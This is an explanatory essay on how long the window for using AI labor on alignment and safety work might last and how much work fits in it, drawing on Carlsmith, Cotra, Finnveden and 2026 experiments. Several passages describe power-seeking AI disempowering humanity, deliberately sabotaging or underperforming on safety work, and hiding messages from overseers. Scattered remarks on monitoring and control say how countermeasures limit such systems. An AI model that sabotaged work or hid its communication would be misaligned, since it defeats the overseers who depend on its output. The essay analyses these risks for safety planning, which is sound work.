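# Takeoff speed and the time available for using AI on safety work

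## What is the window, and what opens and closes it?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence use their own AI systems to write code, run experiments and check results, and they expect those systems to do more of the research as they improve. Much of this AI labor (work that AI systems do in place of people) goes into making AI more capable. Some of it could go into making AI safe, and in particular into alignment, the problem of building AI systems that have the aims their developers intend. Alignment researchers worry that systems with other aims, once capable enough, could take control away from people and keep it.

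The window opens when AI systems become capable enough to help greatly with safety work, and closes when they become so capable that they are too dangerous to use unless someone has first made sure of their aims. Its length depends heavily on the speed of takeoff, the transition from AI that can automate AI research to AI far beyond human ability. Estimates of how long takeoff would last range from days to decades.

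In an early note, the Global Priorities Project argued that a slow takeoff leaves far more time for safety work. It concluded that people should push for a slow takeoff where they have any influence, but aim today's safety research at a fast one, because so little work would get done in that case that each addition would count for more. Buck Shlegeris (2022), in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, argued that takeoff speed also affects who does the work. In a slow takeoff, alignment problems appear early in ordinary commercial systems, and industry has its own reasons to work on them. In a fast one, the danger never becomes much more obvious, and a small group of people who were already worried does most of the research.

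Two possible responses to a short window are delay and handoff. Delay means deliberately slowing or halting progress in AI capability, which would make the window longer. Handoff means letting AI systems do nearly all the safety research and make the related decisions, without people checking most of it. This would not lengthen the window, but is meant to get more done within it.

### Two thresholds on one line

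The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a careful definition of the window in a 2025 essay on what he calls "AI for AI safety". He was then a senior advisor at the funder Open Philanthropy, and now works on the values of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. He calls the window the "sweet spot", a range of capability in which the most advanced AI systems could radically improve our handling of AI risk, if people can get that work out of them, but could not disempower humanity, given our countermeasures. These countermeasures are the security, monitoring and defenses that limit what a misbehaving AI could achieve.

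The first condition covers more than alignment research. Carlsmith has in mind three abilities that AI labor could strengthen: developing new AI capabilities safely, tracking and forecasting how risky a given step is, and holding development back when safety requires it. An AI system would count if it hardened the world's software against intrusion, sped up the development of vaccines against engineered pathogens, or designed a treaty whose terms rivals could verify.

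The second condition is that no attempt by the AI system to take power would have more than a trivial chance of success. A system inside the sweet spot may well want power, since the condition concerns only its options.

Both conditions can be drawn as thresholds on a single scale of capability:

```
less capable -------|=====================|-------> more capable
                    |       window        |
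                 OPENS                  CLOSES
           AI can greatly          AI could disempower
           help with safety        humanity despite
                                   countermeasures
```

The opening threshold depends on what AI can do for safety. The closing threshold depends on the AI and also on the world around it, since better countermeasures push it to the right. Neither is a sharp point in practice, because usefulness and danger both grow by degrees. Still, the picture is enough to turn a distance into a time:

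window in months = distance between the thresholds ÷ speed of progress

Suppose the thresholds lie 24 units apart, where one unit is the progress that developers make in a month without help from AI. At that pace, the window lasts 24 months. If AI labor doubles the pace, the window lasts 12 months, and if it multiplies the pace by eight, the window lasts 3 months. At every point between the thresholds, the AI systems are equally useful and equally dangerous in all three cases, but faster progress gives people less time with each system.

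| Pace of progress | 24 units apart | 16 units apart | 32 units apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI help | 24 months | 16 months | 32 months |
| Twice as fast | 12 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| Eight times as fast | 3 months | 2 months | 4 months |

The distance shrinks if AI becomes useful for safety later than expected or becomes dangerous sooner. The 16-unit column fits a shift of eight units in either case. The 32-unit column fits a world with stronger countermeasures. These add eight months when people do all the research, four months at double speed, and one month at eight times the speed, so the same defensive work adds less calendar time the faster capability advances.

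A constant speed is a simplification. If developers cross the first 12 units at double speed and the last 12 at eight times normal speed, the first half takes six months and the second takes a month and a half. Four fifths of the time then falls in the first half, when the AI systems are least capable. That would leave about six weeks to use the strongest safe AI on the hardest problems.

These units are invented. Researchers who estimate real distances often measure them in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. Progress along that scale need not be smooth. An overhang, which is a stock of unused computing power, software gains or latent ability, would let capability jump across part of the line as soon as somebody started using it.

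### Two feedback loops

The speed in the formula is unlikely to stay constant after the window opens, because AI labor feeds back into AI progress. Carlsmith describes a capabilities loop and a safety loop. In the capabilities loop, people and AI systems work together to make AI more capable, and each advance improves the AI systems doing the work, which brings the next advance sooner. When the gains come only from better algorithms and data, not new chips, this is a software-only feedback loop. It would be strongest after full automation of AI research, when AI can do all the work of AI researchers and engineers without people.

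In the safety loop, developers apply the AI systems they can already use safely to alignment, risk assessment and defenses. The results let them safely use a more capable generation, which does better safety work. Carlsmith sees two ways for this loop to keep the capabilities loop in check. Safety work can outpace capability development, so that the level of capability people can use safely always stays above the level they have built. Or it can restrain capability development by providing better evidence of danger and better ways to agree to stop and to enforce that agreement.

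In the formula, the capabilities loop raises the speed and the safety loop moves the closing threshold further away. The two loops are not evenly matched. As Carlsmith acknowledges, AI systems good enough to open the window are probably also good enough to drive rapid capability progress if a developer sets them to it, so opening the window tends to make it close sooner. Restraint also has a drawback, which he concedes in a footnote. If developers stop building more capable AI, they gain time, but the safety loop gets no better AI labor during that time and is no longer much of a loop.

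Carlsmith argues for using AI labor on safety because AI could speed up capability research while alignment research still has to wait for human researchers. In that case, he expects AI systems to outrun human control quickly, unless people hold back capability development on a large scale and for a long time.

### Beyond the closing threshold

If people build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in every relevant field, the window must eventually close. Carlsmith doubts that countermeasures alone could contain such a system, though he doesn't consider the question settled. He calls the region past the closing threshold the "spicy zone", where AI systems can disempower humanity and safety depends on their motives leading them not to.

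AI systems capable of taking over can still contribute to safety work, provided alignment has advanced far enough to justify trusting them. People are less exposed when a takeover would require many systems to act together along one difficult path, and more exposed when a single system could easily take over in several ways. Before the window closes, people therefore have to learn how to give AI systems motives that humans can rely on, or else keep AI capabilities below the threshold for takeover.

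### How the window can fail

There may be no window. By the time AI systems can transform safety work, they may already be able to disempower humanity despite any countermeasures, and Carlsmith allows that they could gain the dangerous ability first. Some researchers hold a related view, that AI labor will stay unhelpful or unsafe until people have made radical progress on alignment by themselves. Carlsmith attributes a strong version of this view to the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI. As he understands their position in early 2024, even human researchers are not yet capable enough for this work, and humanity should first enhance human intelligence, which would require a long global pause.

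Carlsmith thinks this abandons the most powerful tool available before anyone has seriously tried it, partly because he is fairly hopeful about automated alignment research and doubts that the world could sustain a long pause. Those are reasons to try to use a window if there is one, but they aren't evidence that there is, and he says himself that it is unclear whether one exists.

A window may also exist but pass too quickly to matter. Carlsmith breaks this worry into the size of the zone, the default speed of progress, and people's ability to slow down when they try. Two people who agree that the window would be short by default may still disagree about whether it would be usable, because one may be more optimistic that people could slow down.

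The remaining failure is one of elicitation, which means getting an AI system to do a task as well as it can. The window could stay open for a long time while AI systems produce little valuable safety work. Carlsmith gives two main reasons. People may be unable to tell good alignment research from bad, in which case they can neither train AI systems to do it well nor rely on the results. Or AI systems that seek power may deliberately do worse at safety work than at capability work. More time solves these problems only if people use it to learn how to judge the work and catch the sabotage.

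A misaligned AI would also have reason to sabotage work outside alignment research. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes on AI forecasting and risk, gave two examples in an October 2025 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan is 'use AI to make AI safe'*. An AI that might one day want to threaten people with a bioweapon has a motive to do poor work on biodefense. It also has a motive to botch tools that help people reason, since clearer thinkers might notice that it was misaligned.

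### More than one line, and more than one developer

Even on Carlsmith's account, a single opening threshold is too simple, because each kind of help from AI has its own window and these windows need not open together. He suggests that AI might become good enough to help people coordinate, by finding deals or making promises verifiable, at a lower level of capability than alignment research demands. Cotra leans the other way. She expects AI to help first with safety research that resembles ordinary machine learning, and to lag in negotiation and policy design, because companies train hardest for coding and AI research.

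Commenting at length on Carlsmith's essay, alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote that treating capability as one-dimensional is obviously an oversimplification, though a reasonable one for a toy model. He had more trouble with the idea of a most capable AI that an actor can safely deploy. This could mean the limit for a company that did everything right, for a company with realistic internal coordination, or for the company as it would actually behave, and these limits could be far apart. Every developer also has its own limits, and humanity's survival depends on all of them.

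Carlsmith replied that an earlier essay in his series had named most of these complications, including the many actors, the many dimensions of capability, and the difference between being able to develop something safely and choosing to. He had left them out of the main picture for simplicity and did not regret it. That is reasonable for a diagram, but the presence of several developers changes how long the window lasts. Suppose one company's security gives it a distance of 32 units and a careless rival has 16. The first company's security does nothing to contain the rival's AI, so the world's window closes when the rival crosses its own threshold. Competition also limits how far a careful leader can extend its own window, because its lead time (how long it could stand still before its nearest rival caught up) may be much shorter than the delay it would like.

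Access also differs between actors. Cotra worries that a company with a large lead would keep its best systems to itself, or that computing power would become so valuable for further AI development that outsiders could not afford it. The window might then be open inside one company but closed to researchers in charities, universities and governments. She thought it more likely that the leading companies would be about a month apart when the window opened, and would still be selling access.

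### Crunch time

Cotra calls the critical period "crunch time". It begins when AI has fully or almost fully automated AI research at the leading company, or at several, and progress is much faster than people alone could achieve. The AI systems at that point might not be very dangerous, but much more dangerous ones could be months away. She proposes redirecting as much AI labor as possible from capability research to protective work: alignment first, then patching software, preparing for pandemics, and helping people reason and negotiate. In her reading, the safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all include some version of this.

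Crunch time, as she defines it, begins when AI can do AI research, whereas Carlsmith's window begins when AI can do a great deal for safety. In the most unlucky case she describes, AI systems are brilliant at improving AI but useless for anything else. They advance AI toward superintelligence, and crunch time passes without the window ever opening.

She said the plan needs a period in which AI systems transform safety research but are not yet uncontrollably powerful. People have to be able to notice this period approaching, and it has to last at least six months or a year by default, "without crazy slowdown". If AI went from some threshold of generality to extreme superintelligence within days or weeks, the plan would fail, probably before anyone noticed the change.

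The opening of the window may be hard to notice, because the decisive systems may be ones that a company uses internally and has not released. Companies usually publish test scores when they launch a product, but Cotra wants them to report their best internal scores at fixed intervals, for example every three months. She puts more weight on signs of how much authority AI has inside the company, such as the share of code changes that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. The clearest signal would be research insights arriving measurably faster, though she grants that it would come very late. Companies have commercial reasons to hide all of this, but she wants the figures made public because a warning that reaches only a small government office is unlikely to make a whole society respond.

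The window has to be long enough because institutions change direction slowly. At Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked at the time, a grant proposal could need as many as four layers of approval, and that process wasn't designed for committing a billion dollars to AI labor within weeks. Large companies also struggle to change direction abruptly, so she would like them to gradually raise the share of AI labor that goes to safety beforehand. None had committed to a specific share. She thinks the plan is most likely to fail because a company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable people assigns perhaps 100 of them to safety. With so little labor going to safety, a year-long window would be of little use.

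The dates in the interview have become outdated faster than the conditions. At the time, Cotra expected AI to beat the best human experts at all remote work in the early 2030s. The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026) reports that by March 2026 she had published an article admitting that she had again underestimated AI capabilities.

She thinks the plan needs at least six months to make sense, and she would much prefer longer. Given clear warning of a one-year takeoff, she would vote to stretch it to ten years or more. She sees redirecting AI labor as a partial delay, since progress runs at full speed if all of that labor goes into building better AI and stops if none does, and a society can choose any point in between. She would rather AI capabilities rose slowly over those ten years than stayed flat throughout and then jumped.

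## How much safety work fits into a month of the window?

The number of months in the window is a poor guide to how much safety work fits in it. A developer that has trained an AI system can run many copies of it at once, each working faster than a person, day and night. If 10,000 copies each work at ten times human speed, in one month they do as much research as one person would in more than 8,000 years. But more copies don't speed up every part of the work. An experiment that needs three weeks of computing still takes three weeks, and the people who check the results read no faster than before.

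### Finnveden's sum

In 2023 Lukas Finnveden, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to convert months into researcher time. He imagined a cautious group of developers with a lead over its rivals. The group advances at the same rate as its rivals until its next system would be too dangerous, then stops and uses all its computing power for alignment. Each month of lead becomes a month of work by the strongest AI that the group can safely use.

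Finnveden first needed to know how much such an AI could produce. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* estimates the number of tokens per second from the amount of computation used in training, because the chips that train a model can run copies of it afterwards. The estimate has three steps.

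1. In early 2023 the world's AI chips could perform about 4 × 10²¹ operations per second. Finnveden assigned a quarter of them to one model for a year (3 × 10⁷ seconds), which gives 3 × 10²⁸ operations.
2. Running a model takes about 4 operations per token for each parameter, the adjustable numbers inside it, if the chips achieve half their rated speed. Training takes three times as much, and a common rule called for 20 training tokens per parameter. A model with p parameters therefore costs 3 × 4 × 20 × p², or 240p², operations to train. The budget pays for about 11 trillion parameters.
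3. Each token then costs 4 × 11 trillion operations to produce. At 10²¹ operations per second, the chips produce about 23 million tokens per second.

Because training compute grows with the square of model size in the second step, a model twice as large takes four times as much compute to train but only twice as much to run. Training the larger model in the same amount of time therefore requires four times as many chips, and those chips can run twice as many copies of it as the smaller model's training chips could run of the smaller model. Finnveden concluded that the world would have a great deal of mediocre or specialized AI thinking before it had AI that was broadly better than human experts.

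To convert tokens into researcher time, he assumed that 100 tokens advance alignment as much as one second of a human researcher's work. He split those 100 tokens into ten parallel streams of ten tokens each. At 50 tokens per second, a stream produces its ten tokens in a fifth of a second, so the AI researcher works at five times human speed. It also works 24 hours a day instead of eight, which triples its output, so each AI researcher does 15 months of human work in a month.

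An AI researcher running ten streams at 50 tokens per second uses 500 tokens per second, so 23 million tokens per second would support 46,000 AI researchers. Finnveden's answer was 15,000. He divided 23 million by 100 to get 230,000 researcher-seconds of work every second, then divided that by 15. But the 15 combines a fivefold gain from speed with a threefold gain from working around the clock, which isn't included in the 230,000. Dividing by the fivefold gain alone gives 46,000.

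Finnveden's inputs therefore imply about 58,000 researcher-years of work for each month of lead, three times the total he reported. This error matters less than the uncertainty in the inputs, since he said he had more or less made up the figure of 100 tokens. He also expected the number of copies to grow with the size of training runs, and calculated that a developer could run about 100 times as many if training used a thousand times the compute and took four months.

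### The same sum with 2026 figures

No developer has done a training run as large as the one Finnveden imagined. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, puts the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Vladimir Nesov estimated that the largest models of 2026 took 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations to train. He also estimated that they have about 10 trillion parameters, of which about 1.3 trillion are active, meaning that the model uses them for any one token.

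On Nesov's figures, generating each token takes two operations per active parameter, or 2.6 trillion operations. The training compute could therefore generate 5 × 10¹⁴ tokens. If training took 10⁷ seconds, a little under four months, the same chips could generate 50 million tokens per second. The Grok 4 figure, with Finnveden's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter and the same training time, gives about 12 million tokens per second.

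Both results count only arithmetic, and chips that generate text often spend more time fetching data from memory than calculating. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) took this into account and used measured results to correct its model. It estimated that the world's stock of Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens per second when each request contained 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million when it contained 128,000. The estimate assumes that all the chips run the open model Kimi K2.6 and generate at least 35 tokens per second for each user. Research agents are closer to the second case because their input includes long histories of code and results.

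One company has only part of that capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used computing power equal to 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, and that about half of its computing that year went to research and training. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts each GB200 or GB300 chip as about 2.5 H100s, so the world's GB200 and GB300 chips were equal to roughly 8.6 million H100s. The half that OpenAI used for research and training was about a tenth of that total, enough for some 50 million tokens per second with long inputs.

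The match with the figure from Nesov's estimates is partly luck, because Kimi K2.6 has about a tenth as many total parameters as the models he describes. A larger model would produce fewer tokens on the same chips, but Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year. Fifty million is a reasonable middle figure for one leading company, though it could be several times too high or too low.

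Nesov expected the largest models to run at about 60 tokens per second per stream. At that speed, ten streams use 600 tokens per second, and each AI researcher does 18 months' work in a month.

| | Finnveden's answer | His inputs, recalculated | 2026 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 23 million | 23 million | 50 million |
| Tokens per researcher-second | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| AI researchers at once | 15,000 | 46,000 | 83,000 |
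| Months of work each does in a month | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Researcher-years per month | 19,000 | 58,000 | 125,000 |

The second row is still a guess, but there is now some evidence about how many tokens automated researchers use. A commenter on Nesov's post noted that Anthropic had spent about $22 for each hour of work by automated alignment researchers, at a time when a million output tokens cost $25. That buys at most 880,000 output tokens an hour, or about 240 per second. If an hour of that work accomplished as much as an hour of a person's work, the total in the last column would fall to about 52,000 researcher-years. At 1,000 tokens per researcher-second, it would be 12,500.

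Whether an hour of AI work is worth a human hour depends on the task. Finnveden warned that AI systems will have different strengths from people, so some tasks will be much harder to automate than others. For work that the AI cannot yet do, no number of tokens can replace a second of a researcher's time, so running more copies doesn't help.

### Experiments and waiting

The calculation so far uses every research chip to run the AI researchers, leaving none for experiments. Suppose a company with OpenAI's research fleet of about 870,000 H100-equivalents uses half the chips to run about 42,000 AI researchers and the other half for their experiments. Each researcher then has about ten chips for experiments. But because it works 18 times as fast as a person, it has the use of little more than half a chip for a month for each month's worth of human work it does. A human staff of 1,000 using the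 whole fleet for experiments would have 870 chips each.

AI researchers would therefore have to run far fewer experiments per result than human researchers do, or spend more time on work that needs few experiments, such as theory, writing code or checking arguments for flaws. Alignment research includes plenty of such work, but much of the field consists of training models and observing how they behave. The shortage of chips would also slow research on making AI more capable.

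Extra copies of an AI cannot speed up a line of research in which each step depends on the last. If that research would take one person five years, it still takes more than three months at 18 times human speed. If it includes ten training runs of a week each, those add ten weeks. Extra copies can pursue other lines at the same time, which is valuable when nobody knows which will succeed.

Splitting the work does help within a step. Finnveden pointed out that a model reads its input all at once, much faster than it writes. An AI could split into ten copies that each follow a different line of thought, merge by reading all ten, and repeat. His assumption of ten parallel streams relies on something like this. The method fails when one thought depends on the conclusion of another.

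Delays can be much longer for physical work. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra named stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines as something to begin now, because they take a long time to build and early AI systems may not help much in making them.

### Human checking

A task might take people 100 hours, 90 for research and 10 for review. If AI does the research 15 times as fast, the research takes six hours but the review still takes ten. The whole task then takes 16 hours, a speed-up of about six times. Even if the AI worked instantly, the review would still take ten hours, so the speed-up can never exceed tenfold.

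In general, if people must do a fraction h of the work and AI does the rest s times as fast:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

| Share that people must do | AI part 15 times as fast | AI part 100 times as fast | AI part instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 13 | 50 | 100 |
| 10 percent | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 30 percent | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

If people do a tenth of the work, as reviewers, and AI does the rest 15 times as fast as people would, halving the review time saves about as much time as raising the AI's speed to 100 times human speed.

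The limit on total output is just as severe. A company with 1,000 full-time reviewers could approve 10,000 months of research in a month if each month of research took a tenth of a month to review. The AI researchers in the 2026 sum produce 1.5 million months of research in that time. Reviewing all of it would leave about ten minutes for each month of AI research.

Finnveden raised this objection himself. He imagined a person having to decide whether one line creates a security hole in a huge program, written by AI systems doing research in a programming language they had invented. According to Cotra, people slow the work down if they check everything, but if they stop checking before they have good grounds for trust, they give the AI systems the power to take over.

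The work of the first useful systems may be easier to review than that of later ones. Finnveden expected a group of such systems to get its strength from taking many small steps, dividing up problems, and choosing among many candidate solutions. A person could follow any single step, since none would require a leap that a human couldn't make. That advantage weakens if developers train the whole group on its final results. The systems might then start communicating in numbers that people can't read, or hiding messages in ordinary English.

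He suggested rewarding the systems for proposals that people judge to be good after careful thought, without testing them in the world. This gives the AI less reason to pursue results by means that nobody understands. It also has a major drawback, because taken strictly it would require people to judge a change to a program without running the code.

### Work that is hard to judge

Checking takes longest where nobody has a reliable test of success. Cotra expects AI to do best where people can recognize success quickly, as with code that either runs or fails. A developer can train an AI to write policy papers that readers like, but training one to carry out a year-long plan involving thousands of people is much harder. Training on readers' approval also rewards papers for proposing policies that seem likely to work, whether or not they would.

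More copies can even make it harder to choose among proposals. Suppose AI researchers produce 1,000 proposals, of which ten are sound, and a reviewer judges each correctly nine times out of ten. The reviewer accepts nine of the sound proposals and 99 of the unsound ones, so only about one accepted proposal in twelve is sound. Ten times as many copies would produce ten times as many sound proposals, but the proportion of accepted proposals that are sound would stay the same. Raising the reviewer's accuracy to 99 percent would help more, because about half of the accepted proposals would then be sound.

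AI review works well for results that a computer can check. It is less reliable for open-ended research, because language models used as judges tend to favor their own output. A reviewer with that bias would pass weak research done by AI, even if the reviewer was not deceptive.

### Adding or multiplying

*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a 2025 post, describes two ways to think about what human researchers contribute. In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, and it makes no difference who does it:

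total research = human research + AI research

If people complete 1,000 researcher-years before the window opens and AI then adds 125,000 in a month, the human contribution is under one percent of the total. On this view, it makes little sense to do much alignment research by hand today, and it is better to lengthen the window or prepare to get safe work out of AI.

In the multiplicative model, people direct the AI researchers and judge their results, so what they understand determines how much of the AI labor is useful:

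useful research = human understanding × AI labor

Doubling human understanding then doubles the output of the whole effort. A researcher who spends this year learning a subject will be far more useful during the window, when that knowledge guides thousands of AI copies. One reader found language models useful only for questions the reader could already almost answer, because otherwise the reader couldn't spot answers that were convincing but wrong.

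Another commenter doubted that expert supervision would remain the bottleneck for long. The commenter expected a greater obstacle to be that developers would not dare use their strongest AI because they couldn't oversee it well enough. Better oversight methods, such as monitoring a model's reasoning or having AI systems debate each other, would let people use stronger systems at the same risk of catastrophe, the commenter argued, and would help with every research problem. The post's author replied that nobody can measure that risk scientifically, so "the same risk" has no clear meaning without the fundamental research that the commenter wanted to postpone. The commenter suggested a less demanding test, which was whether the safety team would be equally worried by both plans.

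The two sides disagree less than they seem to. If review is 10 percent of the work, each reviewer can support the output of ten researchers. That rises to 20 if the reviewer is an expert who can judge a result in half the time, or has an oversight tool that halves the amount they must read. Both count as human preparation in the multiplicative model. The additive model fits best where a machine can check the answer, as with a formal proof or a patch that has to pass known tests, because the human share of the work is then close to zero.

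Most alignment work probably lies somewhere between, so preparation is worth more than the additive sum suggests. Finnveden thought that a notable part of the value of current alignment research might come from learning how to automate it later. Vast numbers of automated researchers would be much easier to use if people had already broken the subject into well-defined problems. The commenter who favored oversight also wanted people to work now on problems that AI will be slow to help with, such as policy and the most conceptual questions, and on problems that a few years of effort could make suitable for AI.

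### The share that goes to safety

All these figures assume that the AI researchers work on safety. In Cotra's example, only 100 of a company's 100,000 human-equivalents do, or 0.1 percent. She noted that even this could be more than the company's human safety staff, but that it would be little compared with how fast everything else would be moving.

The 2026 sum gives 125,000 researcher-years per month. Safety work would get 125 of them at a share of 0.1 percent, 1,250 at 1 percent, and 25,000 at 20 percent. A company that gave 20 percent would do as much safety work in one month as a company that gave 0.1 percent would do in almost 17 years, if the AI systems were equally good throughout. Doubling the window only doubles the work, so a company with a very low share has far more to gain from raising that share than from lengthening the window.

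The share of human attention that goes to safety has to rise as well. If review takes a tenth as much labor as the work itself, 1,000 full-time reviewers could keep up with only about 0.6 percent of the AI labor. More AI researchers would then only add to the backlog of unreviewed work, unless the company hired more reviewers or found a safe way to review less. Cotra therefore wants companies to report how they divide their human labor and internal AI use between safety and capabilities, and how much effort they put into training AI for each.

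No company had committed to a specific share when Cotra spoke in October 2025. OpenAI had made a narrower pledge in July 2023, to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over four years. It dissolved the team responsible for that work in May 2024. Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates divide OpenAI's computing between research and serving customers, but do not show how much of the research concerned safety.

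It would be hard to require companies, by law or contract, to devote a share of their computing power to safety. Cotra thought an agreement between companies to reserve half would probably conflict with antitrust law. A legal requirement would need a definition of safety research and auditors with enough technical knowledge to judge whether each team's work qualified. She did not think regulators had such people.

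## Do the helpful abilities arrive before the dangerous ones?

The length of the window for using AI on safety work depends on both how fast AI advances and the order in which abilities arrive. At any given pace, the window is shorter if AI becomes useful for safety later, and there is no window if the dangerous abilities come first.

A January 2026 forecast, *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, contrasts two hypothetical scenarios. In the first, AI speeds up capability research tenfold in 2030, but alignment research gets a large boost only in 2032 because it depends on new concepts. In the second, AI helps people solve key alignment problems in 2030, while a lack of chips delays the speedup in capability research until 2032.

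### Why safety research may come later

AI systems learn best from quick, reliable scores, and much research on making AI more capable produces them. A developer trains a model, tests it, changes the training and tries again. *PostTrainBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can carry out the later stages of training another model, found that agents already beat expert teams on some narrow targets while using far less computing power. The agents tuned each model for a single test, which is easier than building a model that is good at everything.

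Alignment research has no such score. Researchers can't safely give a model real power to find out whether it would misbehave, so they study substitutes, such as tests of honesty, signals from inside the model, and experiments on weaker systems. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts can agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy tasks, where they may not. Writing the code for an experiment is crisp, but deciding what the result implies about a stronger future model is fuzzy, and human judgment on such questions is often wrong.

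Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) argue that this is a problem even if the AI systems are not trying to deceive anyone. When developers use human approval to train AI systems to do research, the mistakes that remain are those reviewers tend to miss. AI systems also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a test file in a way that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

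Combining results is fuzzy too. Suppose five studies each find a model safe, and each has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. The chance that all five are wrong is one in 100,000 if their errors are independent, but it could be close to one in ten if they all depend on the same doubtful assumption. Copies of one AI system share their training and tendencies, so a thousand studies by such copies may add much less certainty than a thousand independent studies would.

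In most sciences, later results expose errors like these. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that an ether carried light until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. But a developer who trusts a mistaken safety assessment may deploy a dangerous system before anyone corrects the mistake. The window for using AI on safety work could therefore seem open when it is not, because AI systems are producing a lot of convincing work that contains a serious error.

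### A ranking of ten research areas

The January forecast tries to rank ten areas of AI research, based on considerations like these, by how soon AI help would make them ten times faster. At that speed, one year would bring as much progress as ten years with current tools. The forecast doesn't give dates.

The author rated each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, giving higher ratings where AI should speed up the work sooner. The two heaviest factors, weighted 2.5 each, are how clear the feedback is and how far progress depends on labor instead of computing power. Reliance on engineering over insight has a weight of 1.5, and short tasks 1. The other weights are 0.5 for commercial incentive, 0.4 for the risk of sabotage by a misaligned AI, and 0.2 for the supply of training data. The final ratings combine the author's ratings with ratings from three language models, in a ratio of five to three.

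| Research area | Kind | Clear feedback | Limited by labor, not chips | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that lets models act as agents | Capability | 7.5 | 6.6 | 7.35 |
| Efficiency of training and use | Capability | 9.1 | 5.3 | 7.09 |
| Generating and selecting data | Capability | 6.0 | 3.9 | 6.22 |
| Later stages of training | Capability | 7.4 | 4.4 | 6.21 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Safety | 3.6 | 7.6 | 5.93 |
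| Control of possibly misaligned AI | Safety | 4.4 | 8.1 | 5.78 |
| Interpretability (how models work inside) | Safety | 3.9 | 7.9 | 5.53 |
| Algorithms for initial training | Capability | 7.5 | 2.1 | 5.37 |
| Oversight of AI stronger than its supervisors | Safety | 3.9 | 6.8 | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 1.4 | 10.0 | 4.04 |

The capability areas average 6.45 and the safety areas 5.21. Four of the five capability areas rank above every safety area. The exception is algorithms for initial training, where progress depends heavily on computing power.

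The result depends mostly on feedback. Without that factor, the averages would be almost equal, at 6.0 for capability and 5.9 for safety. The other heavily weighted factor, chip requirements, favors safety, because most safety research needs fewer chips. Its weight would have to more than double for safety to match capability. That is conceivable during the window, when AI labor would be plentiful and chips would be the main constraint. But alignment theory ranks last even though it needs almost no chips, because it is so hard to tell whether it is making progress.

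The author spent about a week on the forecast and calls the model highly uncertain, especially the weights. The model leaves out how well each kind of work divides among many copies of an AI, where people would slow the work down, the effects of partial automation, and whether researchers would move between fields. A general advance in AI might also speed up all ten areas almost at once, in which case the order would matter little. In a discussion of the forecast, the author conceded that it would be much less relevant if the most capable AI came from a different approach than today's language models.

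One commenter expected capability research to lose some of its advantage as AI improves, because testing whether an AI can handle week-long tasks takes a week unless researchers find a faster measure that predicts the result. Much alignment research could still use tasks that take minutes or hours. The commenter made exceptions for efficiency work, which doesn't change what the AI can do, and for initial training, where a model's skill at predicting text is already a quick and useful measure.

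### AI that is good at little except AI research

Ajeya Cotra's unlucky case, in which AI excels at AI research and nothing else, is an extreme version of this lag. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, host Rob Wiblin objected that such a narrow system could not take over either. Cotra replied that the danger would come at the end, when the narrow systems might find, almost by blind search, a new design that quickly grew into a general superintelligence.

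She was hopeful for two reasons. First, the safety researchers she knew were already getting large speed-ups from AI. Second, a company could use AI that is good at AI research to build the abilities it lacks, for instance by having it develop a version that is good at biodefense or moral philosophy.

If filling the gaps takes three months and superintelligence is six months away, half the available time is gone before the new system starts work. The company also needs a way to tell whether the new system is any good. Laboratory results could show this for parts of biodefense, but the trainers would have no such check in philosophy or policy.

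### What AI safety researchers achieved in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which AI systems worked on an open safety problem. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked how a weak model can train a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising AI smarter than they are. The weak model was a teacher with half a billion parameters, and its student had four billion. The student had to learn which of two chat replies people preferred, although its teacher often got this wrong. The measure was the share of the gap between them that the training recovered:

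share recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher scored 60 percent and the student could reach 80 percent with correct labels, recovering 23 percent of the gap would bring the student to 64.6 percent. Recovering 97 percent would bring it to 79.4 percent.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best result was 23 percent. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing results on a forum. They reached 97 percent after a total of 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000.

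The comparison favors the AI in some respects. At eight hours a day, the two researchers would have worked a combined 112 hours, a seventh of the AI total. They tuned existing methods, while the AI systems could invent new ones. The AI systems could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them select whatever happened to do well on that test. Still, $18,000 is little for a research project, and a developer could run hundreds of such teams at once.

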